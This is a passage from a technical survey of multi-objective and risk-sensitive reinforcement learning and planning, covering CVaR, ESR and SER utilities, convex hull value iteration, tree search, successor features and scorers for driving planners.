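Suppose a planner compares two actions whose results depend on whether an oncoming driver gives way, which is equally likely either way. The first action scores (1, 1) for progress and safety if the driver gives way and (0, 0) otherwise. The second scores (1, 0) in one case and (0, 1) in the other. A scorer that predicts the average for each objective perfectly would give both actions (0.5, 0.5), and multiplying those averages gives 0.25 for both. But multiplying the scores within each outcome and then averaging gives 0.5 for the first action and 0 for the second.

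No combination rule can distinguish these actions using only their average scores. The scorer has to predict which scores occur together, using the *joint distribution*, which gives the probability of each complete score vector. A planner that uses a weighted sum doesn't need the joint distribution, because both actions have the same average weighted score.

### An agent that needs to remember its rewards

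Under ESR, the best action can depend on rewards the agent has already received. In the earlier example from Vamplew and Foale, where utility is the smaller total, an agent that remembers whether its random first reward was (4, 0) or (0, 4) always gets a utility of 4, while one without this memory averages 2. Under SER, memory wouldn't help in this example, because an agent that chose its second reward by tossing a coin would have an average return of (4, 4), and so a score of 4.

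Adding a running total of past rewards to the state provides this memory. But Vamplew and Foale point out that the agent then needs a reward signal for as long as it operates, even if its policy never changes again, whereas an ordinary agent needs one only while it is learning. Earlier work had overlooked this practical requirement.

Keeping a running total of rewards is easy in a video game or in online trading, where the same software can supply rewards in training and in use, but it is harder for a robot. Researchers have used thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers to measure how well robots were doing as they learned to fold clothes, open doors and handle liquids. A robot that needed the running total would also need this equipment after training, and it couldn't follow its policy properly if the equipment failed. A policy trained in simulation has a similar problem if its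 rewards depend on variables available only in the simulator. Some tasks don't require the policy to remember past rewards, such as those in which rewards arrive only at the end of an episode.

Vamplew and Foale suggest replacing the missing signal with a learned *reward model*, which predicts the reward for each step. Training one is fairly simple because the true rewards are available during training. But a second example shows how the substitute can fail. The agent can begin with the same random step as before or with an action that guarantees a total of (3, 3). An agent that will see its rewards should take the random step and then even out the totals, for a utility of 4.

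Now suppose the agent follows this policy but gets its running total from the reward model. The state after the random step is the same whichever reward arrived, so the model can only predict the average, (2, 2). The agent never encountered that total in training, and whatever it does next will be wrong half the time. The agent averages 2, although the other first action would have guaranteed 3.

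Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend using the reward model during training if the true rewards won't be available later. This works in their example, where the agent would learn to take the certain 3, but it could mislead the agent if a fixed reward of (2, 2) followed the random step. The model would then predict a total of (4, 4), with a utility of 4, while the true total would be (6, 2) or (2, 6), with a utility of 2. An agent trained only on predicted rewards would choose the random step over the certain 3. To avoid this, a designer could let the agent observe only the predicted total but judge its training episodes by the true rewards.

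### Why an average cost hides rare disasters

Uncertain outcomes also make actions hard to score when there is only one objective. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car doesn't crash on average. They note that judging each action by its worst possible outcome is too cautious, because a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage.

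*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, lies between these extremes. It is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. If the fraction is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as the fraction shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst case. An older measure, *value at risk*, gives only the outcome at the edge of that fraction and does not reflect how bad the outcomes beyond it are.

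Suppose a car can take one of two routes. The main road has a 10% chance of a scrape that costs £100, and the back lane has a 1% chance of a crash that costs £1,000. Otherwise neither route costs anything.

| Measure | Main road | Back lane |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | £10 | £10 |
| Value at risk, 5% | £100 | £0 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | £100 | £100 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | £100 | £200 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | £100 | £1,000 |

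The two routes have the same average cost, and value at risk favours the one with the crash. CVaR at 5% favours the main road. On the back lane, the worst 5% of trips are the 1% that crash, at £1,000 each, and 4% that cost nothing, so their average cost is £200. At 10% the routes tie again, so CVaR reveals a rare disaster only if the designer chooses a small enough fraction.

Many descriptions define CVaR as the average of all costs beyond the value at risk. That would give £1,000 for the back lane at 5%, which is wrong, because the shortcut is reliable only when costs vary continuously. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) gives a formula that also works for separate outcomes like these:

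CVaR = the smallest value, over all *w*, of *w* + E[max(cost − *w*, 0)] / α

Here α is the chosen fraction. For the back lane at 5%, the smallest value is 10 / 0.05 = 200, at *w* = 0. The same formula works on a list of sampled outcomes, with the sample average in place of E.

Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk. They argue that robots should also use measures that, like CVaR, meet a set of basic conditions. One condition, *monotonicity*, is that an action can't count as riskier than another if its cost is no higher in any outcome. Another, *subadditivity*, is that the risk of two costs together can't exceed the sum of their separate risks, since one may be low when the other is high.

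Subadditivity matters for a planner with several objectives because, with CVaR, the order of operations affects even a weighted sum. Suppose the returns are again (4, 0) and (0, 4), each with a 50% chance, and a policy is judged by its average over the worst half of outcomes. Adding the two entries first gives 4 in every episode, so the worst half also averages 4. Taking the worst half of each objective separately gives 0 and 0, and their sum of 0 combines two bad results that never happen together. A designer who wants to limit each kind of harm may still prefer separate measures, but adding them can make a policy look much riskier than it is.

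### Ranking trajectories by their bad futures

Zhao and colleagues apply CVaR to driving. Their planner RiSE-Drive keeps the cameras, network and 64 candidate trajectories of DrivoR, the planner from *Driving on Registers*, but replaces the scorer. The new scorer predicts how each candidate would turn out under four different future conditions. It also estimates ten points on the candidate's range of outcomes, from worst to best. Higher outcomes are better here, so the tail is the average of the two lowest points. The planner picks the candidate with the highest value of

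mean − *a* × (mean − tail) − *b* × spread

where *spread* is the standard deviation across the four conditions, and *a* and *b* are weights. Each outcome is already a single number, so the scorer combines the objectives before it considers the range.

RiSE-Drive raised DrivoR's score from 93.1 to 94.2 on the first version of NAVSIM and from 48.3 to 51.3 on the second. On HUGSIM, a simulator in which the car's actions affect what happens next, the average score rose from 35.7 to 39.5. The new scorer also predicts further consequences of each trajectory, so these gains don't show how much the tail term contributed.

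The spread term can break Majumdar and Pavone's monotonicity condition. Suppose one candidate scores 0.5 under all four conditions, and another scores 0.5 under three and 0.9 under the fourth. The second is at least as good under every condition, but with *a* and *b* both at 0.5, it gets 0.46 and the first gets 0.5. The planner therefore picks the first, because the 0.9 adds more to the second candidate's spread penalty than to the rest of its score. The tail term alone can't cause this as long as *a* is no more than 1.

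Four conditions can also miss rare disasters. If they were random samples, a disaster with a 1% chance would appear in at least one of them only about 4% of the time. The conditions are learned, so they may cover dangerous cases better than random samples, but CVaR can't account for a crash that the scorer fails to predict. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) also averages over the worst cases, which are the smallest predicted clearances between the car and other road users. It then calibrates the whole procedure against what those road users actually did.

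### Tree search with the utility of whole returns

*Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Decision Making with Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2021) presents an early planner for ESR. Monte Carlo tree search simulates possible sequences of actions. In each round, the planner follows a path through the tree to an unexplored point, adds a new action there, simulates the rest of the episode with random actions and uses the result to update every point on the path. Ordinary versions record the average future return at each point. This planner adds the rewards already received to the simulated future rewards and applies the utility function to the total before recording anything.

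The planner also keeps several running averages of utility for each action. Whenever a simulation produces a new utility, the planner tosses a simulated coin for each running average to decide whether to add the utility to that average. The averages differ a lot when there is little data and grow closer as data accumulate. To choose what to simulate next, the planner picks one running average at random for each action and follows the action whose picked average is highest. This makes it try actions whose value is still uncertain.

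The "distribution" in the method's name is therefore over an action's *average* utility, not over the different outcomes the action could have, so the planner couldn't use it to calculate CVaR. After the search, the planner takes the action with the highest average utility, and any caution about risk comes from the shape of the utility function.

Hayes and colleagues ran four experiments, each averaged over ten runs:

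- **Investment.** With a utility function that penalised losses heavily, the planner learned within about 400 episodes to invest nothing, which was the best policy. Q-learning didn't settle on a stable policy.
- **Fish and wood.** An agent has 13 steps to catch fish and collect wood, and needs two pieces of wood to cook each fish. The planner did better than EUPG, the best earlier method for ESR. Q-learning and C51, which learns a distribution of future returns, both failed because they ignored what the agent had already collected.
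- **Power generation.** The planner controlled one generator in a city's supply during a storm and got the highest utility of the four methods tested. The utility was a weighted sum, for which SER and ESR agree, so this result says little about the choice between them.
- **Treasure and sharks.** In a version of Deep Sea Treasure where sharks can damage the submarine, the planner maximised SER instead. It reached the best possible utility after about 100 episodes, and a version of Q-learning didn't reach it at all.

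These results showed that searching with the utility of whole returns was practical on small problems. The comparisons are with methods from 2021 or earlier, and the planner needs a simulator it can run many times before each action. Other tree searches keep sets of vectors because the utility function isn't known in advance.

### What Peng and colleagues prove

Peng and colleagues asked how much computation it takes to find a nearly optimal policy for ESR. The obvious method considers every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. They prove that most of this detail is unnecessary. The best action depends only on the current state *s*, the running total **R** and the number of steps left, *t*. Without discounting, the best achievable utility satisfies

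V(*s*, **R**, *t*) = the maximum over actions of E[V(*s*′, **R** + **r**, *t* − 1)]

where **r** is the next reward vector and *s*′ the next state. When no steps are left, V is the utility of **R**. This is the Bellman equation with a running total added, and the utility function comes in only at the end.

The running total can take infinitely many values, so Peng and colleagues' algorithm, RAVI, rounds it down to a grid. They prove that with a fine enough grid, the policy's expected utility is within any chosen margin of the best possible. The computing time grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, but exponentially with the number of objectives. For an episode of 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, a grid with a spacing of 1 has about 10,000 possible totals for two objectives and 10 billion for five.

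The proof assumes that each state and action gives a fixed reward, though the next state may be random. It also assumes that a small enough change in the totals can't change the utility by much. This rules out a strict threshold, which makes an episode worthless once damage passes a limit. RAVI needs the probabilities of moving between states as input, but a second algorithm with a similar guarantee learns them by exploring.

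In tests on a taxi task and a task of collecting resources among enemies, RAVI had the highest average in 19 of 22 comparisons with four other methods. Its advantage was clearest with five groups of taxi passengers, where the geometric mean of rides per group was 2.3, compared with 1.2 for the next best method and 0 for a weighted sum. But with two groups and utility equal to the smaller of their ride counts, RAVI scored 3.0, while a simple method that alternated between policies scored 4.1. Peng and colleagues used a coarser grid than their proof requires, so the guarantee didn't cover these runs. The results support keeping a running total, but the test environments had no randomness, so the tests don't show how well RAVI handles uncertainty.

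### Newer learning methods

Neural networks trained for ESR can handle larger problems but don't come with the same guarantee. In *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues extended C51 to learn the joint distribution of returns, which a vector of averages leaves out. For each action, their network predicts a probability for every cell of a grid of possible return vectors. The agent adds its running total to each vector, applies the utility function and averages the results.

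On a small test problem, the network correctly distinguished a certain return of (3, 3) from an even chance of (11, 1) or (1, 11), whose probabilities it estimated at 52% and 48%. On Deep Sea Treasure with a penalty for returning late or with too little treasure, it learned a better policy than two earlier methods did, using half as much training. But on a two-objective task where utility was the larger of the two values, it scored 0.855, while both earlier methods scored 0.885.

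The grid also grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With 51 intervals per objective, the number C51 uses, the grid has 2,601 cells for two objectives and about 345 million for five. A driving planner that predicts five scores would need a more compact way to represent which results occur together.

Kim and colleagues train policies for ESR using only a fixed set of recorded episodes. They give each step a reward equal to the change in utility it causes, so the rewards in an episode add up to the utility of the whole return. Standard algorithms can then learn from the recordings if the state includes the running total. On a simulated four-legged robot with a utility that favoured going far in one direction, this method scored 1,251, compared with 1,221 for a weighted sum with all its weight on one direction. The nonlinear method therefore gained little when a single objective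 was nearly the right target.

SER doesn't fit the Bellman equation either, because an action's worth depends on the policy's average return over all episodes, so an agent can't judge the action from its own consequences alone. Applying a nonlinear utility function to a noisy estimate of that average also gives a biased result. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces this bias with a more careful sampling method. It proves that, for concave utilities, learning a policy within ε of the best takes roughly 1/ε² samples, the same rate as for a single reward.

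## Scores that depend on later actions

The value of an action depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards, and different objectives may call for different next steps.

Suppose an agent can choose Stop, which gives a return of (7, 7), or Continue. After Continue it must choose Left, which gives (10, 0), or Right, which gives (0, 10). Nothing is random and there is no discounting. The value vector of Stop is fixed, but that of Continue depends on the agent's later policy. It is (10, 0) if the agent will go Left and (0, 10) if it will go Right.

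With a weighted sum and a weight of *w* on the first objective, Stop scores 7. Continue scores 10*w* if the agent then goes Left and 10(1 − *w*) if it goes Right. Continue is therefore the better action when *w* is above 0.7 or below 0.3, and Stop is better in between. Two common ways of valuing Continue get some of these cases wrong:

| Value given to Continue | Choice with equal weights | Choice if only the first objective counts |
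|---|---|---|
| (10, 10): each objective assumes its own best next step | Continue (wrong) | Continue |
| (5, 5): the average of Left and Right | Stop | Stop (wrong) |
| Both (10, 0) and (0, 10) | Stop | Continue |

No policy can achieve (10, 10). An agent that plans with this score chooses Continue for a predicted combined score of 10, but gets 5 when it could have had 7. The average can instead undervalue Continue. Someone who cares only about the first objective could get 10 from Continue, but the average of (5, 5) ranks it below Stop. Keeping both vectors avoids both errors because the planner applies the weights to each vector before choosing.

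### Learning a separate value for each objective

Q-decomposition, a design from 2003, gives each objective its own learner and reward. Each learner estimates every action's value, usually written *Q*, for its objective, and a central rule picks the action with the highest total value across the learners.

The learners improve their estimates with the Bellman equation, so each has to assume some next action. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) sets two ways of choosing it side by side. Either each learner assumes the next action that is best for its own objective,

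*Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*) ← *r*ₖ + γ × the largest *Q*ₖ(*s*′, *b*) over all actions *b*

or all the learners assume the same next action *b*\*, the one with the highest total over all objectives:

*Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*) ← *r*ₖ + γ*Q*ₖ(*s*′, *b*\*)

If each learner scores Continue using its own best next action, Continue gets (10, 10), because one learner's score is based on Left and the other's on Right. If both use the same next action, Continue totals 10 whether the rule picks Left or Right, so the planner chooses Stop, which totals 14.

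In Q-decomposition, all the learners update their scores using the same next action, the one the agent actually takes. This update rule is called Sarsa, and with it the learners together arrive at the best overall policy. If each learner instead uses ordinary Q-learning, which assumes the agent will next take the action that learner scores highest, the overall policy can be worse.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* that sharing works when every learner sees the full state, because adding up the learners' updates then gives exactly the Q-learning update for the summed reward. The agent therefore learns the same behaviour as it would from a single reward, and the separate values show how much each reward contributes to the total. The proof doesn't cover learners that each see only part of the state. In that case, the shared action may depend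 on something a learner can't observe, and that learner's estimates may never settle.

When each learner scores actions as if its own best action will follow, the agent can repeat a bad choice forever. Laroche and colleagues describe an agent that stands between two goals and can go to either one or stay where it is. Reaching a goal ends the episode. Suppose each goal is worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going to a goal scores 1. Staying scores 1.8, because each of the two learners adds 0.9, the discounted value of reaching its own goal on the next step. At the next step the scores are the same, so the agent stays again and never reaches either goal.

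Laroche and colleagues call such a state an *attractor*. They compare an agent stuck there to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't decide between food and water. Tossing a coin would save the donkey, since its options are equally good, but randomness doesn't help an agent that overvalues staying. Removing the option to stay may not help either, because the agent can wander among many such states without reaching a goal.

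They prove that attractors can't occur if, for every learner, no action is worse than losing a turn. Scheduling problems in which each learner tracks the progress of one task can meet this condition. Navigation doesn't, since a step towards one goal is often a step away from another. In experiments on a simplified Ms. Pac-Man, learners that each assumed their own best action would come next became very unstable when the game contained some noise. Learners that shared the next action got similar scores and coped with the noise.

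### The Hybrid Reward Architecture

Still, the learners' values are easier to learn when each learner can assume different later actions. In a maze, the value of reaching one piece of fruit depends on little more than the agent's position, whereas the value of collecting all the fruit in the best order depends on every piece that is left.

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes a network with several outputs, or *heads*, each of which learns the value of every action under one part of the reward. The agent adds up each action's values across the heads and takes the action with the highest total. In the basic version, each head learns its values as if the next action will be the best one for its own part of the reward. According to the paper, choosing actions by these totals generally doesn't lead to the best policy. The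 method is meant to give the agent a good policy that it can learn quickly.

In the version that worked best, each head scores actions as if the agent will act at random from the next step on. All the heads then score the same future, so their sum is the true value of acting at random rather than an unachievable total. Continue would get (5, 5). An agent with equal weights would correctly stop, but one that put all its weight on the first objective would also stop, which would be a mistake. Laroche and colleagues prove that assuming random behaviour rules out attractors, but warn that it makes the agent short-sighted.

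In the first test, an agent had to collect five pieces of fruit on a 10-by-10 grid, with one head for each of the ten places where fruit could appear. The method clearly outperformed DQN, a standard single-value method, using an identical network. Giving each head only the information relevant to its own fruit improved the results further, while the corresponding change made DQN worse.

The larger test was the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. Each pellet, fruit and ghost had its own reward. The method relied on nearly 1,800 small value functions, most of them for reaching a particular place on one of the four maps. All were calculated under the assumption of random movement.

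| Ms. Pac-Man score | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier result | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with the same object positions | 2,423 | 589 |

A3C is another single-value method. When Van Seijen and colleagues gave it the same object positions instead of the raw screen, it scored about as badly as before. The better input alone therefore doesn't explain their method's result, but their method also used other knowledge of the game that A3C didn't get. Its designers had chosen which objects deserved a reward and based each object's weight on the points it was worth.

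At first, the penalty for touching a ghost was 1,000 points, and the agent's scores rose to about 10,000 and then fell. When only a few pellets remained, the penalty outweighed the points still to be won, so the agent struggled to finish levels. To fix this, another problem of scale, the researchers rescaled the summed value of everything that earns points to run from 0 to 1 and reduced the ghost multiplier to 10.

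The paper also reports the maximum possible score of 999,990, but the version that reached it memorised the actions that had completed each level and replayed them from the same fixed start, so the score shows little about separate values. Single-value agents also improved later. By 2019 the best had a median score of about 20 times the human level over 57 Atari games, so splitting the reward is not the only way to play such games well.

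### Keeping every vector that some weights would select

Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, avoid assuming any one later policy. Their algorithm, convex hull value iteration, stores a set of value vectors for each action in each state. It updates a set in four steps:

1. For each state that could come next, collect the vectors stored for all the actions available there.
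2. Discard the vectors that no weights would select, which leaves the convex hull.
3. Multiply the remaining vectors by γ and add the immediate reward vector.
4. If chance decides which state comes next, take one vector from each possible state, average them by probability, and do this for every combination.

In the example, the state after Continue has the vectors (10, 0) and (0, 10). Each is best under some weights, so both stay and form the set for Continue. At the start, the agent can choose among (7, 7), (10, 0) and (0, 10).

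The fourth step needs combinations because the agent can respond differently in each state. Suppose Continue leads to one of two junctions with equal probability. The agent can choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10) at one junction, and between (8, 2) and (2, 8) at the other. That makes four plans, with averages of (9, 1), (6, 4), (4, 6) and (1, 9). The middle two lie on the line between the other two, so whatever the weights, at least one of the outer plans has a weighted sum as high as theirs, and the algorithm can drop them.

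The algorithm repeats these updates for every state and action until the sets stop changing. A short proof shows that, for any fixed weights, taking the best weighted vector on each side of the update gives the ordinary update for a single weighted reward. One run therefore finds the best policy for every possible set of weights, so a person can change the weights afterwards and look up the new best policy without more learning.

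Barrett and Narayanan illustrate the result with a guinea pig in a maze with four stores of food. The amounts of hay and carrot in the stores are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). An animal that puts a weight above 0.6 on hay should go to the first store, one that puts a weight above 0.6 on carrot should go to the second, and any other should go to the third. The fourth store, like Edge out, is not the best choice under any weights.

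They also applied it to an agent that collects two resources from a grid and may meet enemies on the way. Each of six policies was best for some choice of weights. The policies ranged from fetching one resource while avoiding every enemy to fetching both by a direct route that risked meeting enemies.

The stored sets can also reveal a person's preferences if they act rationally on a weighted sum of the objectives. In the Stop/Continue example, a person who stops must have a weight on the first objective between 0.3 and 0.7, and a person who continues and then goes Left must have a weight of at least 0.7.

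### How large the sets become

However, the sets can be very large. In the worst case every policy is best for some weights, and a problem with only 20 states and four actions has about a trillion policies. The number of combinations also grows quickly. If an action can lead by chance to any of four states, each with ten vectors, there are 10,000 combinations to consider before any pruning.

Barrett and Narayanan estimate that with four or five objectives, a straightforward version multiplies the computation needed for ordinary learning by up to the fourth power of the number of vectors in a set. They think the extra work is unlikely to be an undue burden with five objectives or fewer. That seems optimistic for anything but a small problem, since ten vectors in a set could multiply the computation by as much as 10,000. Two or three objectives are much easier to handle because faster methods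 exist for them.

They suggest two ways to save work. If every weight must be positive, the algorithm can ignore the parts of the hull that only negative weights would select. It can also store why it kept or dropped each vector. As the values settle, it then only has to check that those reasons still hold, which takes less computation than finding the hull again.

### Searching a tree of sets

Value iteration updates every state, including those the agent will never visit, whereas tree search concentrates on what can happen from the current state. The usual version of tree search stores an average return for each action, and the (5, 5) in the example is one of these averages.

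Continue's average depends on how often the search tried each branch. If a share λ of the simulations that continued went Left, the average is (10λ, 10 − 10λ). With λ at 0.8, it is (8, 2), so somebody who cares only about the first objective would correctly continue, but somebody who cares only about the second would wrongly stop. When λ is between 0.3 and 0.7, both would wrongly stop. A search with one fixed set of weights can correct this error because it tries the better branch more and more often, which moves the average towards that branch's score. The error matters when one search has to serve people with different weights.

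Painter and colleagues use a similar example to argue that each point in the tree needs a set of vectors. Their convex hull Monte Carlo tree search runs simulations like an ordinary tree search, but updates the sets along the simulated path much as value iteration does. It doesn't need the weights in advance, whereas the distributional tree search of Hayes and colleagues needs a utility function from the start.

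The search also needs a way to choose what to simulate next. Painter and colleagues draw random weights for each simulation and choose actions that look promising under those weights, using an adapted version of a method called *contextual zooming*. For each action, the method starts with one average score for the whole range of weights. Once it has enough data for a range, it adds an average for a narrower range inside it. Most of the effort therefore goes into actions that still look good under weights that come up often.

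One way to measure the search is by its *regret*, the gap between the best possible weighted return and the simulated policy's expected weighted return. To keep regret low, the choice of action must depend on the weights. For example, if one action gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), a search that ignores the weights has an average regret of 0.25 per simulation, however long it runs.

The experiments used an enlarged Deep Sea Treasure, in which a current sweeps the submarine off course 1% of the time:

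- **Seven columns.** Over 100,000 simulations, average regret kept falling only with contextual zooming. With three other ways of choosing actions, based on hypervolume, dominance and the Chebyshev rule, total regret grew in proportion to the number of simulations.
- **Thirty columns.** Convex hull value iteration reached the full front first. The tree search with zooming kept improving, while the other three levelled off.
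- **Three to 80 columns.** With a limit of 25,000 updates, the tree search found more of the front than value iteration once there were 40 columns or more.

Tree search is worth using when a problem is too large to solve completely in the time available. The evidence comes from one family of grid problems with two objectives and three to five runs per setting.

### Convex hull search for language-model workflows

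Lu, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *MoFlow*, apply this search to a larger practical problem. A *workflow* is a plan for combining several calls to a language model, such as writing a program, testing it and revising it. A good workflow should be accurate, cheap and fast, robust when a question is reworded, and consistent when it runs again. Earlier workflow generators optimise accuracy or a single weighted sum, so a user with different priorities has to run the generator again.

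MoFlow builds each workflow one step at a time. A language model proposes up to four next steps, the search selects one, and the model fills in its details in up to three ways. Each node in the search tree stores a set of five-number vectors. As in Painter and colleagues' search, every simulation draws new weights and uses contextual zooming. Most objectives can't be measured until a workflow is complete, so a small network predicts their values for unfinished workflows. When a prediction is too uncertain, MoFlow completes a few versions of the workflow and runs them.

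MoFlow departs from the exact method where chance is involved. If chance decides between Left and Right after Continue, with equal odds, the correct vector is (5, 5). MoFlow keeps both (10, 0) and (0, 10), as if the agent could choose the outcome. A user who cared only about the first objective would choose Continue, expecting 10, but get 5 on average, less than the 7 from Stop. Lu and colleagues accept this bias because merging sets takes far less computation than combining them. They also point out that the bias affects only which workflow the search selects, since all their reported results come from running the finished workflows.

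They compared MoFlow with six earlier generators on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and question answering, using eleven sets of weights. They adapted the earlier generators to all five objectives and ran them again for each set, but used one MoFlow search for all eleven sets, without giving it the weights. The table gives the hypervolume of the resulting workflows on new problems. The last column uses the best earlier generator for each row, so it combines results from several of them.

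| Benchmark | MoFlow, online | MoFlow, offline | Best earlier generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 31.39 | 33.02 | 29.85 |
| MATH-Hard (mathematics) | 21.69 | 21.85 | 21.87 |
| MBPP (programming) | 34.92 | 35.14 | 27.71 |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 7.54 | 6.89 | 7.30 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 18.42 | 20.39 | 20.17 |
| HotpotQA-Hard (questions) | 30.14 | 29.27 | 30.35 |

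MoFlow's online version averaged 24.02 and its offline version 24.43, against 21.66 for the best single competitor. MoFlow clearly beat the earlier generators only on MBPP and AIME. On the other four benchmarks, its better version was within about 3% of the best earlier generator, and differences that small are weak evidence with one random seed and at most 50 test problems. Still, a search run without the test weights did about as well as methods tuned to each of them. When Lu and colleagues repeated the AIME test with three other language models, MoFlow came second each time.

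MoFlow's online version runs workflows during its search and used 116 to 597 million tokens per benchmark. An earlier generator used roughly 62 to 316 million for all eleven sets of weights, so MoFlow can save tokens only when users want further trade-offs, which it can look up without another search. The offline version runs no workflows while searching and used about 3 million tokens. That figure excludes the tokens used to run the 801 workflows its network learned from, which came from the online searches on the same six benchmarks.

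In a direct test of contextual zooming on AIME with Claude Haiku 4.5, replacing it with any of the three alternatives that Painter and colleagues had tried reduced the hypervolume by 12% to 17% and increased token use. MoFlow also shares the limit of every method based on weighted sums, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't deliberately select a compromise like Edge out.

### Reusing stored policies under new weights

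Storing complete sets often takes too much memory, but an agent may already have a few policies trained for particular weights. Each policy determines how later actions are chosen, so its value vectors are well defined. The agent can store these vectors and apply new weights to them.

In this line of work, the vectors are called *successor features*. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of measured features. An action's successor features are the expected discounted totals of those features if the agent takes the action and then follows a given policy. When the features are the rewards on the separate objectives, the successor features are the value vector for that policy. If ψᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the vector for action *a* in state *s* under stored policy *i*, and **w** holds the new weights, the action's value under that policy is **w**·ψᵢ(*s*, *a*), which can be computed without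 further learning.

*Generalised policy improvement* compares all the stored policies at every step. For each action it finds the stored policy that would make the action most valuable under the new weights, and then it takes the action with the highest such value:

chosen action = the *a* with the largest maxᵢ **w**·ψᵢ(*s*, *a*)

Suppose an agent has two stored policies, each trained for a single objective. One continues and goes Left, and the other continues and goes Right. With equal weights, Continue scores 5 under either policy and Stop scores 7, so the agent stops, although neither stored policy would have done so. The agent avoids the impossible (10, 10) because it adds up the objectives for each policy before taking the maximum, whereas separate learners take the maximum for each objective first.

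If the stored vectors are exact, the new policy is at least as good as every stored policy, in every state and for any weights. An agent that chooses this way once and then follows the stored policy that gave the highest value does at least as well as it would by following any stored policy from the start. For the same reason, choosing this way again at the next step can't make the result worse, and neither can doing so at every later step.

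Despite this guarantee, the new policy can still be worse than the best one available. If the agent had stored only the policy that goes Left, and then cared only about the second objective, Continue would score 0 and Stop would score 7. The agent would stop, even though continuing and then going Right would score 10. If the weighted values have errors of up to ε, the new policy can also fall short of the best stored one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and errors of up to 0.1, the shortfall could be as large as 2.

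*Strategy Masking* (2025) changes an agent's priorities more simply. It splits the learned value into parts for particular behaviours and hides some of them when the agent chooses an action, so a user can adjust the agent's incentives after training. The example suggests a risk, because masking changes the weights but the remaining values still assume the old later policy. Suppose an agent learned its values with weights of 0.4 on the first objective and 0.6 on the second, and all the values assume that it will later go Right. Continue's vector is then (0, 10). If the user hides the second objective, Continue scores 0 and the agent stops, although it could now get 10 by continuing and then going Left.

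### A model trained to predict one reward

A planner with a good model of the world could work out the consequences of a new policy when it needs them. Whether a learned model allows this depends on what it learned to predict. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which plans by tree search inside a model it has learned. MuZero matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero without being given the rules of the games, and its median Atari score was about 20 times the human level.

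MuZero turns what it observes into an internal state and predicts how that state will change after each imagined action. At each step it predicts the next reward, the value of what follows and the probability that the search would choose each action. The reward and the value are single numbers. Training penalises errors in these predictions over five imagined steps. The internal state doesn't have to match the real state or contain enough information to reconstruct it. Schrittwieser and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the model doesn't use capacity on irrelevant details.

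He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how well such models predict the results of different policies. They trained 80 agents on balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. The models accurately predicted the next few rewards for the policy that had collected the training data, but their errors grew as they predicted further ahead. The errors were also larger for sequences of actions that this policy was unlikely to choose. On the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training made large errors in predicting the results of the better policies that the same agents learned later.

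This limited what planning could find. MuZero's search normally favours actions to which its policy network gives a high probability. When He and colleagues removed that preference and estimated later rewards by simulating random actions, planning with the learned model failed completely on the landing task and on Breakout. On the pole task it worked to some extent, but far less well than planning with a perfect model. They conclude that the policy network also keeps the search where the model is accurate. In Go, with the policy network still guiding the search, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero did as well as a search with a perfect model, even with a hundred times the search time used in training.

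Neither paper changes the reward after training, so the following point about changing weights is an inference. Suppose MuZero learned the Stop/Continue example with equal weights. Left and Right would each give a reward of 5, and the model could represent them identically. If the user later cared only about the first objective, such a model couldn't be used to find which of them gives 10.

Training the model to predict a vector of rewards would remove that problem but probably leave another. An agent trained with equal weights learns to stop, so its later data contain few examples of Left and Right, whose outcomes it needs to predict when the weights change. Collecting data under many different weights, as Painter and colleagues' search does, should help. A different training target might also help. He and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other kinds of model, and suggest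 that models trained to reconstruct the agent's observations may generalise better when data are scarce.

A scorer that rates complete driving trajectories has less of this problem, because each trajectory already fixes the car's actions up to the trajectory's end. New weights can change which trajectory the planner picks, but each trajectory's scores still refer to the same actions.

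## Driving planners that predict a score for each objective

Recordings of human driving give a scorer few examples of bad trajectories to learn from, because each scene contains only the trajectory the driver took, which nearly always ends safely. Designers get the missing examples from a simulator like NAVSIM's. The simulator moves the car along a trajectory that nobody drove, checks the result against the true positions of the other road users, and labels the trajectory on each objective. One recorded scene can supply thousands of labelled trajectories this way.

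A car on the road can't run this check, because the simulator requires everyone's positions over the next four seconds. Designers therefore train a network to predict the simulator's labels from sensor data alone. This is a kind of *distillation*, in which one system (the student) learns to reproduce the output of another (the teacher). Here, the teacher has better information than the student.

For a pass/fail label *y*, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the usual training penalty for a prediction *p* is the binary cross-entropy:

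penalty = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

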